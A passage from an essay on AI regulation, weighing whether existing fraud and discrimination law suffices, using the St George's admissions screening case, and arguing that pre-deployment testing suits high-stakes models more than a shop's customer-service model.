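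The other objection is that existing law already covers most of the harm. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the email, and a new rule about models won't deter someone who is already willing to break that law. Ordinary discrimination law was enough for the Commission for Racial Equality to find against St George's when Britain had no AI law.

That case also shows where existing law is weak. The program had been screening applicants for years by then, and the people it turned down had no way of knowing why. A law enforced only after a complaint does little for people who can't tell they've been harmed. It also does too little when the harm is irreversible, as it could be with a biological design model. Testing and record-keeping before deployment are easier to justify in those cases than for the shop's model. A customer whose complaint about a double charge goes to the wrong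 department will notice, and the shop can fix the mistake the same day.
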